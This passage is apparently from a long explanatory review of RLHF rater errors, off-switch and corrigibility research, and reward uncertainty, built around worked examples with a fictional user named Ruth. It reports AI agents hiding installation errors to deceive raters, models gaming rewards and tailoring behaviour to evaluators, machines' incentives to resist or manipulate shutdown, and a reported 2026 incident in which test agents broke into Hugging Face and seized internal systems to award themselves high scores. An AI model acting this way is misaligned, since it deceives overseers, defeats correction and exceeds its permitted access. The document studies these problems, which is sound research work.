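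### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who reasons correctly can still approve of the wrong thing if they can't see important facts. In 2024, Lang and colleagues assumed that raters judge the outcome they believe occurred, and proved that RLHF then leads to deception under certain conditions.

In one hypothetical case, an agent installs a program on Ruth's computer, and a rater sees only the log. A working installation is worth 4 and a broken one 0. If the log shows no errors, the rater thinks there is a 75% chance that the program works, and so values the result at 3. If the log shows that the installation failed, the rater values the result at 0.

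An agent whose installation has failed can leave the error message in the log or suppress it. Suppressing it makes the fault harder to repair, so the true value falls to −1. But a rater who sees the clean log still values the result at 3, so with β = 1 raters choose the concealed failure over the admitted one 95% of the time. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes its performance look better than it is.

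They also describe overjustification, in which an agent makes the result worse in order to impress the rater. If the installation has worked, a very detailed log could prove it beyond doubt. Suppose having to read through the clutter lowers the result's value to Ruth from 4 to 3.5. The rater, who would have valued a short, clean log at 3, still prefers the detailed one 62% of the time.

Raters who learned that agents hide errors could trust clean logs less, but they would then also undervalue honest successes. Better tools for checking the installation would help more. Checking may be easy when an agent has installed one program, but very hard when it has worked on a company's systems for a month.

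Mistaken human beliefs cause problems for IRL too. When Ruth pushed at a jammed door because she thought it would open, a robot that misjudged her beliefs concluded that she enjoyed pushing. The new difficulty is that the agent being judged partly controls what the rater believes, and training rewards it for using that control.

### Raters who want different things

Some of what looks like rater error is disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but doesn't appear in the data, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They proved that ordinary preference learning combines such raters' preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it would beat the others.

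Imagine that 60% of raters like an answer recommending citric acid best, then one recommending a shop-bought descaler, then one recommending vinegar. The other 40% like the shop-bought descaler best, then vinegar, then citric acid. These are the shares of raters who prefer each answer to each alternative:

| Answer | Against citric acid | Against shop-bought | Against vinegar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
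| Citric acid | – | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| Shop-bought | 40% | – | 100% | 140% |
| Vinegar | 40% | 0% | – | 40% |

If raters see all the pairs equally often, the reward model scores the shop-bought descaler highest, although 60% of raters like citric acid best. Without the vinegar answer, citric acid would have scored highest.

The shop-bought descaler may well be a fair compromise, since no rater puts it last. But the developer didn't choose that compromise, and the result depended on which answers happened to be in the data. Every rater in this example is consistent and knows what they want, so a better model of human irrationality wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of scores for each answer, so that the developer can spot hidden disagreement where the range is wide. They reported that this made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to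 get round its safety training.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

If developers know which choices are probably mistaken, they can pay less attention to them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, did this by varying β, which the standard method keeps the same for every comparison. In their version, a language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

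β = σ(k(θ − D)).

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. β is near 1 for choices that look sound and near 0 for choices that look biased, which therefore hardly affect the reward model.

One example is the psychologists' story of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who worries about discrimination. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The judge examines both the question and the rater's answer, so a rater who answers the Linda question correctly keeps almost full weight.

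This can overturn a majority. Suppose three in four raters choose the wrong answer. With β = 1 for every choice, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by log 3, or about 1.1. If the judge instead sets β to 0.1 for the wrong choices and 0.9 for the right ones, the best-fitting reward model scores the right answer higher by about 1.7.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They simulated biased raters, rather than using people, by marking the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons out of four. On the larger of their two datasets, with about 29,000 cases, the untrained model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time. Training on the simulated preferences with a fixed β cut this to about 2%, while training with the varying β raised it to 67.6%. When only half of the labels were biased, accuracy was 47.9% with the fixed β and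 82.7% with the varying one.

The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. The method improved accuracy over a fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%. On the smaller dataset, the trained model also did better than the untrained one, but with only 21 test questions the difference could have been due to chance.

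Horter and colleagues write that the system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". That seems too generous, because on the larger dataset they used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct the judge where it consistently pointed the wrong way. They also chose k and θ by how well these settings separated correct choices from biased ones. Someone therefore had to decide which choices were mistakes. This is easy in the Linda problem, where probability theory gives the correct answer, but we have no comparable theory for deciding whether Ruth's liking for a sympathetic answer is a bias.

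They acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model decides that people didn't mean what they said. They respond that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence suits the questions they tested, but it would cover much less of what people ask a chatbot.

### Shared moods and mistaken beliefs

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss errors caused by the conditions under which raters work. They suggest that raters under sustained stress may start to favour different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and propose a way to audit for it, but don't claim to have found the effect in any particular model.

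Averaging removes such shifts only if they point in different directions. Suppose a plain answer is better than a warm one by 0.5, so rested raters choose it 62% of the time. Strain adds 1 to the warm answer's appeal, so strained raters choose the plain one 38% of the time. If half of the comparisons come from each group, the plain answer wins 50% of them, and the reward model gives the two equal scores. More comparisons under the same conditions would give the same result.

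If raters who work under the same conditions tend to err together, the data contain less information than their quantity suggests. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two of 1,000 judgements, the average is about as precise as one from 91 independent judgements. The usual quality check, whether raters agree, can't detect an error they all share. A judge that looks for biased answers might miss it too, since choosing the warm answer is sensible for some users.

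Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk concede that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than people who rank chatbot answers. The same workers may do both jobs, but published datasets rarely record how long someone had been working or what they had just read. Companies that employ raters could investigate this much more easily than outside researchers.

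Raters' beliefs may be easier to model than their moods. In 2025 Lang and Patrick Forré proposed that developers interpret feedback by first modelling what raters believe the AI system did. In the installation example, raters preferred a clean log to an admitted failure by 3 points. A developer who knows that raters put the chance of success at 75% after a clean log can divide 3 by 0.75 and conclude that a working installation is worth 4 points more than a broken one. With that value and a record of what the agent actually did, the developer can stop rewarding concealed failures.

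But two outcomes that always leave raters with the same beliefs remain indistinguishable. If raters never see any sign of whether an installation left Ruth's computer open to intruders, their choices contain no information about how much that matters. Lang and Forré also showed that a developer doesn't need an exact account of raters' beliefs if the developer's model of those beliefs is flexible enough to include the true account. They tentatively proposed building such a model from a language model's internal representations. The language model would then have to represent what raters are likely to misunderstand, much as Horter's judge had to know what counts as a bias.

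### People who are still learning what they like

Some mistakes disappear with experience. In a game that Chan and colleagues studied in 2019, Ruth makes such mistakes while learning which of three unfamiliar kinds of coffee bean she likes. A robot tries to help her, but it can't see how much she enjoys each cup. They found that people who do better alone aren't always easier to help. Someone who drops a kind of bean after one bad cup may give up on good beans too soon, but the robot can infer a lot from her choices about how each cup tasted.

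Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, returned to this problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Their robot only watches and predicts, but they allow Ruth's choices to change her situation, and they assume less about how she learns. In one version, they assume only that her average loss per step, compared with acting as well as possible from the start, shrinks towards zero.

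Under that assumption, the robot can find out what is best for her by simply guessing that yesterday's choice was the right one. If each day's coffee is worth between 0 and 1 and Ruth loses 12 points in total by experimenting, the robot loses at most 13 by guessing. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to learn how much she likes each kind. If she settles on the second kind of bean, her choices might look the same whether it is slightly better than the others or far better.

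The robot can learn more if Ruth stays Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of each kind's value approach the truth. Her early misjudgements then matter less as the mornings pass, so the robot can infer the rewards from how often she picks each kind. The method also needs the sum of the rewards to be fixed in advance, because her choices can't reveal it.

These results apply poorly to raters. Ruth learns because she drinks the coffee, but a rater who approves the vinegar answer never finds out what happened to the machine, and so gets no feedback that would make their judgements more accurate. Practice may even teach raters to give whatever judgements the company's quality checks reward. Developers could apply the idea behind these models by telling raters how some of the answers they approved turned out, although this would be slow for advice whose effects take months to appear.

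### How far the old problem has returned

Christiano's argument applies unchanged to systematic rater errors in preference data. But most rating tasks are narrow, so simple error models do less harm than they would in ambitious value learning. The shared problem supports the view that reward modelling absorbed IRL, but it also absorbed the part that Christiano considered unsolved.

Developers have some advantages over Ruth's robot. They can hire specialists, give raters more time, pad answers to measure how length affects ratings, and ask the same person again a week later. Language models can also recognise common mistakes such as forgetting the hob, which counts against the claim that nothing has changed.

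Raters, however, face a problem that Ruth did not. Preference fine-tuning searches for answers that raters approve of, and when a rater's mistake is easier to produce than a good answer, the search can find answers that cause the mistake. The studies by Wen and Lang describe this problem. Earlier models of human irrationality mostly left it out because they treated the person as someone to observe.

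### AI judges and automatic checks

Replacing raters with an AI judge removes fatigue and hurry, but not necessarily the errors. Horter and colleagues note that language models pick up people's cognitive biases from human writing during pretraining, and their judge did no better than chance on some types. Training a judge on human comparisons directly passes on the raters' preference for longer responses. If the judge instead follows written principles, the people who write them can make mistakes, and the model can misinterpret them.

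Human review may also stop being an alternative. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. He says this is difficult because such systems can obscure what they are doing. An AI judge could have the same trouble as the rater who saw only the log.

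Confident prose can sway a human rater, but it can't change the result of an automatic check such as a test suite. Somebody still has to write the tests, though, and a program can pass them without doing what whoever wrote them wanted. The human error is then in the design of the check rather than in a rater's judgement, as it was when a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for each piece of dirt it cleaned up.

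Christiano, who had by then joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described a more serious version of the problem in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to the introduction to the lectures that he and Wiblin published, current training methods produce models that "want high scores" and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

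His main example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he told the audience that AI agents in an OpenAI test had found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks. The agents inferred that evaluators would penalise any cheating they noticed, and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how the evaluation worked. In less than a week, the agents had taken control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores.

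No rater had to be biased for this to happen. The agents targeted the scoring system itself, which is a different problem from a reward model that slightly overvalues long answers. A better model of rater errors would still have some use, since developers who reward cheating by mistake may teach models to look for more chances to cheat. But correcting mistakes in the scores would not address the agents' interest in how they are scored.

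Christiano also said in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). To do that, a system has to infer what a person wants from limited evidence, as value learning researchers hoped machines would. But it infers what will satisfy the evaluator, which may not be what Ruth needs.

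People disagree about how far such behaviour would spread. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi reports the claim that models trained in a hurry will by default pursue high scores, including in the real world. He lists several ways in which an incident like the one in July could end less badly. The system might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time. One attack during a test can't establish which outcome is typical, but it does show that agents can act against the scoring process without anyone telling them to.

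According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways developers didn't intend, will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. On that view, modelling raters' mistakes is useful for today's assistants, but for much more capable systems, even scores that matched Ruth's wishes exactly would leave inner alignment unsolved.

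## Why uncertainty about the objective was meant to make machines defer

If a robot has the wrong idea of what Ruth wants, she can switch it off, unless it stops her. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to stop her even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't deliver any once someone has switched it off. Researchers call the challenge of building a useful machine that still lets people switch it off the shutdown problem. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to solve it by adjusting the machine's reward, but at best they could make a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The Berkeley researchers who introduced assistance games proposed instead that the machine should be unsure of its objective, so that it would treat a person reaching for the switch as evidence about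 what that objective is.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a single decision. Suppose the robot is deciding whether to throw out an old bag of coffee beans. Doing so is worth U to Ruth, which is positive if she wants the beans gone and negative if she wants to keep them. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

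A rational Ruth lets the robot go ahead only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)],

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because Ruth prevents all the bad outcomes and none of the good ones.

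In an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, an agent unsure of its reward can replace the distribution over rewards with its average and behave exactly as before, because it never learns more about the reward. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more by waiting, so the distribution matters. For waiting to help, Ruth's decision must also depend on U. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

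### A person who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. Ruth is more reliable than a toddler, but suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. If the robot is 60% confident that the action is good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, while acting is worth 2. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 9 and waiting only 7.5, so the robot acts without waiting for her answer.

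| Robot's confidence that the beans should go | Acting | Waiting, Ruth never errs | Waiting, Ruth errs 20% of the time | Robot's confidence after she says no (20% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 27% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 | 50% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 100% |

With these stakes, the robot stops waiting once its confidence exceeds Ruth's reliability. If it starts out 95% confident that the beans should go, a refusal would still leave it 83% confident (last column), so waiting would only give her a chance to make a mistake.

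Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked this out for a Boltzmann-rational person and a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that Ruth lets the robot go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend closely on U. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Boltzmann-rational people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake. With β = 1, Ruth would get a decision worth 10 wrong about once in 22,000 tries, so an error rate of 20% is a much harder test.

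*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to other beliefs and kinds of irrationality. It models an irrational person as someone who picks whatever is worst for them, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises as unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) instead assumes a person with limited rationality who tells the robot some of their preferences before it decides. It proves that uncertainty is then necessary for the robot to leave its switch alone.

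In the bean example, a robot that ignored its uncertainty and stored only the average, U = 2, would calculate that waiting for a fallible Ruth is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so it would act at once, even though waiting is worth 4. This supports the view that RLHF lost something important by dropping the distribution over rewards.

### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The robot should become more confident about what Ruth wants as it learns from her. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out that once it has learned all it can from her, it no longer has a reason to defer, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference. If the robot is confident and wrong at that point, Ruth needs the switch more than ever, but the robot has no reason to let her use it.

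Shah accepts that such a machine would stop deferring but doesn't think this is bad. If its list of possible rewards and its behavioural model were correct, it would be right about the reward by the time it stopped. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, he says, but parents who complied would not be helping. We distrust machines that optimise a fixed reward because we expect the reward to be wrong, whereas this one would have taken great care to get it right. If it expected to shape the world for a billion years, it would be worth taking a thousand of them to answer a single question if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

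Shah is right about a robot whose 95% confidence is justified, since it shouldn't defer to someone who is right only 80% of the time. But the robot calculates its confidence from its own model of Ruth. A robot that has mistaken her forgetfulness about the hob for a preference may treat an order to turn it off as one of her occasional slips.

Shah concedes that nobody knows how to specify the model correctly, and that the margin for error may be narrow and would be narrower without a working off switch. But he doubts that a slightly wrong model would produce a machine that would kill people, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to die. This argument is reassuring about outcomes on which nearly everybody agrees, but less so about the long-term questions in ambitious value learning, where there is much less evidence.

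Even a correct goal may not leave people in control. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a machine that is certain its goal is total human welfare and sees no benefit in being overruled. It has no reason to kill people, but it has a reason to make sure that those who could switch it off never do. If 1,000 of eight billion people control the switch, manipulating them affects about one person in eight million, so even a small gain in total welfare from avoiding shutdown could outweigh the loss to them. Clark accepts that the argument identifies an incentive but does not predict how strongly any real system would respond to it. He also says that the incentive reverses for a machine that is uncertain of its goal, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and its overseers are rational enough.

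But an uncertain robot may have sources of information other than the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such a robot might disable its switch, consult those sources and then decide. If Ruth's robot could learn for certain from her messages whether she wants the beans, reading them and then acting alone would be worth 6, compared with 4 for waiting for her fallible answer.

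### Wrong starting assumptions

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants and may also have a programming error elsewhere. It chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better whatever θ is, so nothing the person communicates about θ can change the robot's choice, and the robot also ignores an instruction to shut down.

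The robot is faulty and θ is 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if everything goes as well as possible in the other cases, the average is about −1. Programming the robot to automatically obey shutdown instructions makes a positive average possible again, because the person can always recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the one place where the shutdown instruction works, the faulty version does so and the average is negative again.

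Engineers could reward the robot for shutting down, but a large reward would make a correctly programmed robot shut down too. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, an idea called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, the outcome depends on trivial details. The faulty robot accepts shutdown if the detour would bring it a slight net loss, but takes the detour if it would bring a slight net gain.

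Defenders of objective uncertainty can reply that the robot should also have allowed for a sign error. Carey answers that it would then have to allow for every error that could matter, which is far too much to calculate, and that any shortcut would have to be free of mistakes. He prefers a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system as a player in an assistance game, so his objection is to relying on uncertainty alone.

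In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined how much obedience reduces a robot's usefulness when its model is correct, and what happens when the model is wrong. They proved that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the person is rational. If Ruth asks for the right drink 80% of the time, an obedient robot will never be right more often than that. A robot that learns from her orders can eventually be right nearly every time, but it will then follow only about 80% of them.

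This advantage depends on the robot's list of possible rewards. Suppose the robot assumes that Ruth's enjoyment of coffee is θ times its strength, where weak is −1, medium 0 and strong 1. Then she must like strong coffee best if θ is positive and weak coffee best if it is negative. No value of θ makes medium the best choice, so the robot will ignore a request for medium coffee the first time she makes it.

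Milli and colleagues found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model omits a feature the person cares about, and more obedient when the model includes irrelevant features. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest treating disobedience as a warning sign. A robot that fits the reward by maximum likelihood can be expected to follow almost any first order. If it would disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey instead.

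This partly answers Carey, who describes an error that a similar check would miss. A robot that can't tell two of a person's actions apart will predict the person's orders perfectly, but it may always carry out the worse one.

### Private information

In the original game, Ruth knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but still assumes that the person is rational and that the machine shares her goal exactly.

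In one of their examples, a person we'll call Ruth wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has an older or newer type of deletion program, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

| | Older program | Newer program |
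|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, Ruth can't tell from its request which program it has. On version 1 she expects an average of −1 and refuses. On version 2 she expects 2 and agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs the older program without asking and waits only when it has the newer one. Ruth then knows that any request is for the newer program, so she agrees on version 2 and refuses on version 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan for both therefore has the assistant sometimes bypass her, even though she makes no mistakes and the assistant wants only what she wants.

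The assistant could instead tell her which program it has. She could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and it would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues proved that this works whenever one side can tell the other everything it has observed, because the other can then safely make the decision. But they also found cases in which allowing a limited message makes the assistant defer less. Giving the person more information or the assistant less can have the same effect. An AI system that has worked on a company's software for a month could not tell a person everything it has seen.

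Their game has only one round and assumes that answering has no downside for the person. Garber and colleagues cite 2022 work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results of the original game depend on the same assumption. When questions annoyed Ruth, for example, the robot stopped asking once it was sure enough that she wanted coffee.

### Having no preference about when to stop

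Some researchers have looked for machines that accept shutdown without being uncertain about their objective. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It applies to agents that satisfy several standard conditions of rational choice and care about tampering with a shutdown button only for its results. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will try to press it if it prefers what would happen with the button pressed. Thornley also argues that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

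His solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It can prefer one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. If the robot will be switched off at nine, it prefers making two good coffees by then to making one. But it has no preference between any outcome in which it stops at nine and any in which it runs until noon. An extra coffee at eleven doesn't change this, just as the offer of a larger flat in one country didn't give the person who couldn't choose between two countries a preference. The robot therefore has no reason to go to any trouble to stay on.

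Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines in 2026. In small grid worlds, the agents collected coins and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for showing no tendency towards longer or shorter games. They came close to the best possible score on both.

Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that picks a length at random averages 50.5 coins, whereas one that always extends the game gets 100. Both get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the length it chose, although they acknowledge that this differs from everyday usefulness. Thorstad calls such a loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting, because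 he thinks the case for expecting resistance to shutdown is weaker than it looks.

Thorstad's reason is that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change a machine's preferences in a similar way. The request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and a machine that respects people's wishes may care whether it has ignored them. Thorstad accepts that machines won't always do what people want, but he thinks this falls far short of showing that a machine would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

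Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't establish that shutdown will be difficult. But his first reason repeats the off-switch argument, which a programming error can defeat, as Carey's faulty robot shows. His second reason assumes that developers have already made the machine respect people's wishes.

### Ranking deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference part of the objective. The machine's utility has five parts, in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects that close off later options, and doing the task. The higher parts have so much more weight that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

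In the bean example, weights of 43 for waiting, 30 for the switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 1 for the task would satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The robot scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once, so acting at once lowers its weighted total by 86. Acting could add at most 44 for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 20 for the task, a total of 85. The robot therefore waits even if it is completely certain about the beans.

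Nayebi's machine also waits when it has private information, which is a response to Garber and colleagues. In the file example, always waiting without explaining would reduce the average from 1.75 to 1. But the machine can send truthful messages, and if it told Ruth which program it had, the average would be 2.

The drawback is that the machine defers even to people who shouldn't be in charge, so the self-driving car would defer to the toddler. Nayebi proves that a machine can be perfectly deferential and still leave people worse off. To guarantee a benefit, he uses conditions from *Human Control* (2023), which treats a shutdown problem as solved if the expected result for people is not negative. One condition is that the person always switches the machine off when, given what they know, letting it continue looks worse than stopping it.

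Nayebi also limits how often a machine with a learned version of these utilities would fail. With the weights above, if the learned utility is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the machine plans perfectly, it fails in at most about 9% of single decisions. But this requires a limit on the largest error, and a small average error doesn't provide one, as in the example of the invented descaling instruction.

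The theorem for longer tasks has a stricter condition, which is that each safety margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total weight, where γ is the discount factor. The margin for side effects can't exceed that part's own weight, which is less than a quarter of the total, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward one step away would then count for less than a ninth as much as an immediate one, which rules out most useful planning. The single-decision result is therefore much more persuasive than the claim about agents that work over many steps.

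*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* combines ranking with the assistance game. A fixed preference about shutdown doesn't work, because a robot that always valued being on would resist shutdown and one that always valued being off would switch itself off. The value of stopping therefore has to depend on what Ruth has just said, and no amount of success at the task can outweigh her instruction. The paper acknowledges that such a preference is hard to learn from preference data.

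### When uncertainty is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. More uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't make the original argument more reliable by giving the robot as much uncertainty as possible.

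The argument still gives a machine good reason to ask when it is trying to do what the person wants, its uncertainty covers the ways it might be wrong, and the person's answer is easy to get and more reliable than its own judgement. A household robot could often meet these conditions, because Ruth knows whether she wants her beans. A machine far more capable than its overseers would meet them less often, since it would know things they don't and have other ways to learn what they want.

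The argument is a weaker reason to omit a separate rule that the robot must always wait for approval. When the robot is 95% sure about the beans and Ruth errs 20% of the time, such a rule appears to lower the expected payoff by 1.5, from 9 to 7.5. But if the robot is right less than 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, Ruth is better off with the rule.

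## How preference-trained models handle uncertainty and correction

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for Ruth because it has a probability distribution over what she wants, which her answer can change. Standard RLHF does not give a language model such a distribution.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that reward models fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula "provide no uncertainty". A score of 2 looks the same whether the reward model has learned from thousands of similar answers or from none. Reinforcement learning then pushes the score as high as the drift penalty allows. Some researchers modeled uncertainty about people's preferences while learning the reward but, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), discarded it when training the policy.

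*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harm this can do. A user asks for a brief, practical tip, and the language model writes four answers. The reward model gives 8.0 to a short, useful answer and 20.0 to a padded one full of bold type and buzzwords. A common training method subtracts the group's average, here 9.0, from each score and divides by the spread. The useful answer gets −0.15 and the padded one +1.66, so training makes the useful answer less likely.

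### Penalising disagreement between reward models

In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Where the five disagree, at least some of them must be wrong. A developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance.

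Suppose all five give a score of 2 to a sensible answer about descaling. Four give 1 to an invented instruction that would ruin Ruth's machine, and the fifth gives it 12. The invented instruction averages 3.2, so it still ranks higher under averaging. Its lowest score is 1, and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is −6.48. Both are below 2, so the sensible answer ranks higher under either of the other rules.

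Coste and colleagues used the ensembles to pick the best of many answers. The results were up to about 30% better than with a single reward model, or about 75% better when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation with only a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance. But a larger reward model replaced human judges throughout, so the study could not detect mistakes that this model and the ensemble shared.

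*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared mistakes. The researchers pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data, but on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretrained networks disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles of models from different pretrained networks worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking. For instance, assistants still overused formulaic layouts because every reward model scored them highly. If all five reward models gave the invented instruction 12, the variance would be zero and so would the penalty. Flattery would also go unpenalized if every reward model learned from the same raters to score it highly.

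Hahami and colleagues later showed that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

score = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the possible rewards r. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 1, the invented instruction scores 1.22, which is enough to reject it. The bell-curve version gives −6.48 again, lower than any of the five reward models gave, because four low scores and one very high one don't form a bell curve.

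The formula assumes an adversary who tilts the rewards downwards. A Bayesian derivation without the adversary removes both minus signs, and the invented instruction then scores 10.4. Uncertainty about a reward therefore makes training cautious only if the designer decides it should. Hahami and colleagues present only theory and did not train a language model this way.

### Bayesian reward models and score ranges

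Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have tried to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts probability distributions on the features of each answer and on how much each feature counts. Both distributions favour values near zero, which makes the reward model less likely to rely on incidental features such as length. On test pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for the Bayesian one.

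They then trained a language model on the new reward, and two experts compared its answers with the original model's on 50 requests. On average, the experts preferred the new model 51% of the time and the original 31%. That is encouraging, but the original model had no extra training, so the comparison can't show how much the Bayesian part helped.

Pan and colleagues instead predict a range for each score. During training, an answer with a wide range gets less weight:

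weight = V / (V + N),

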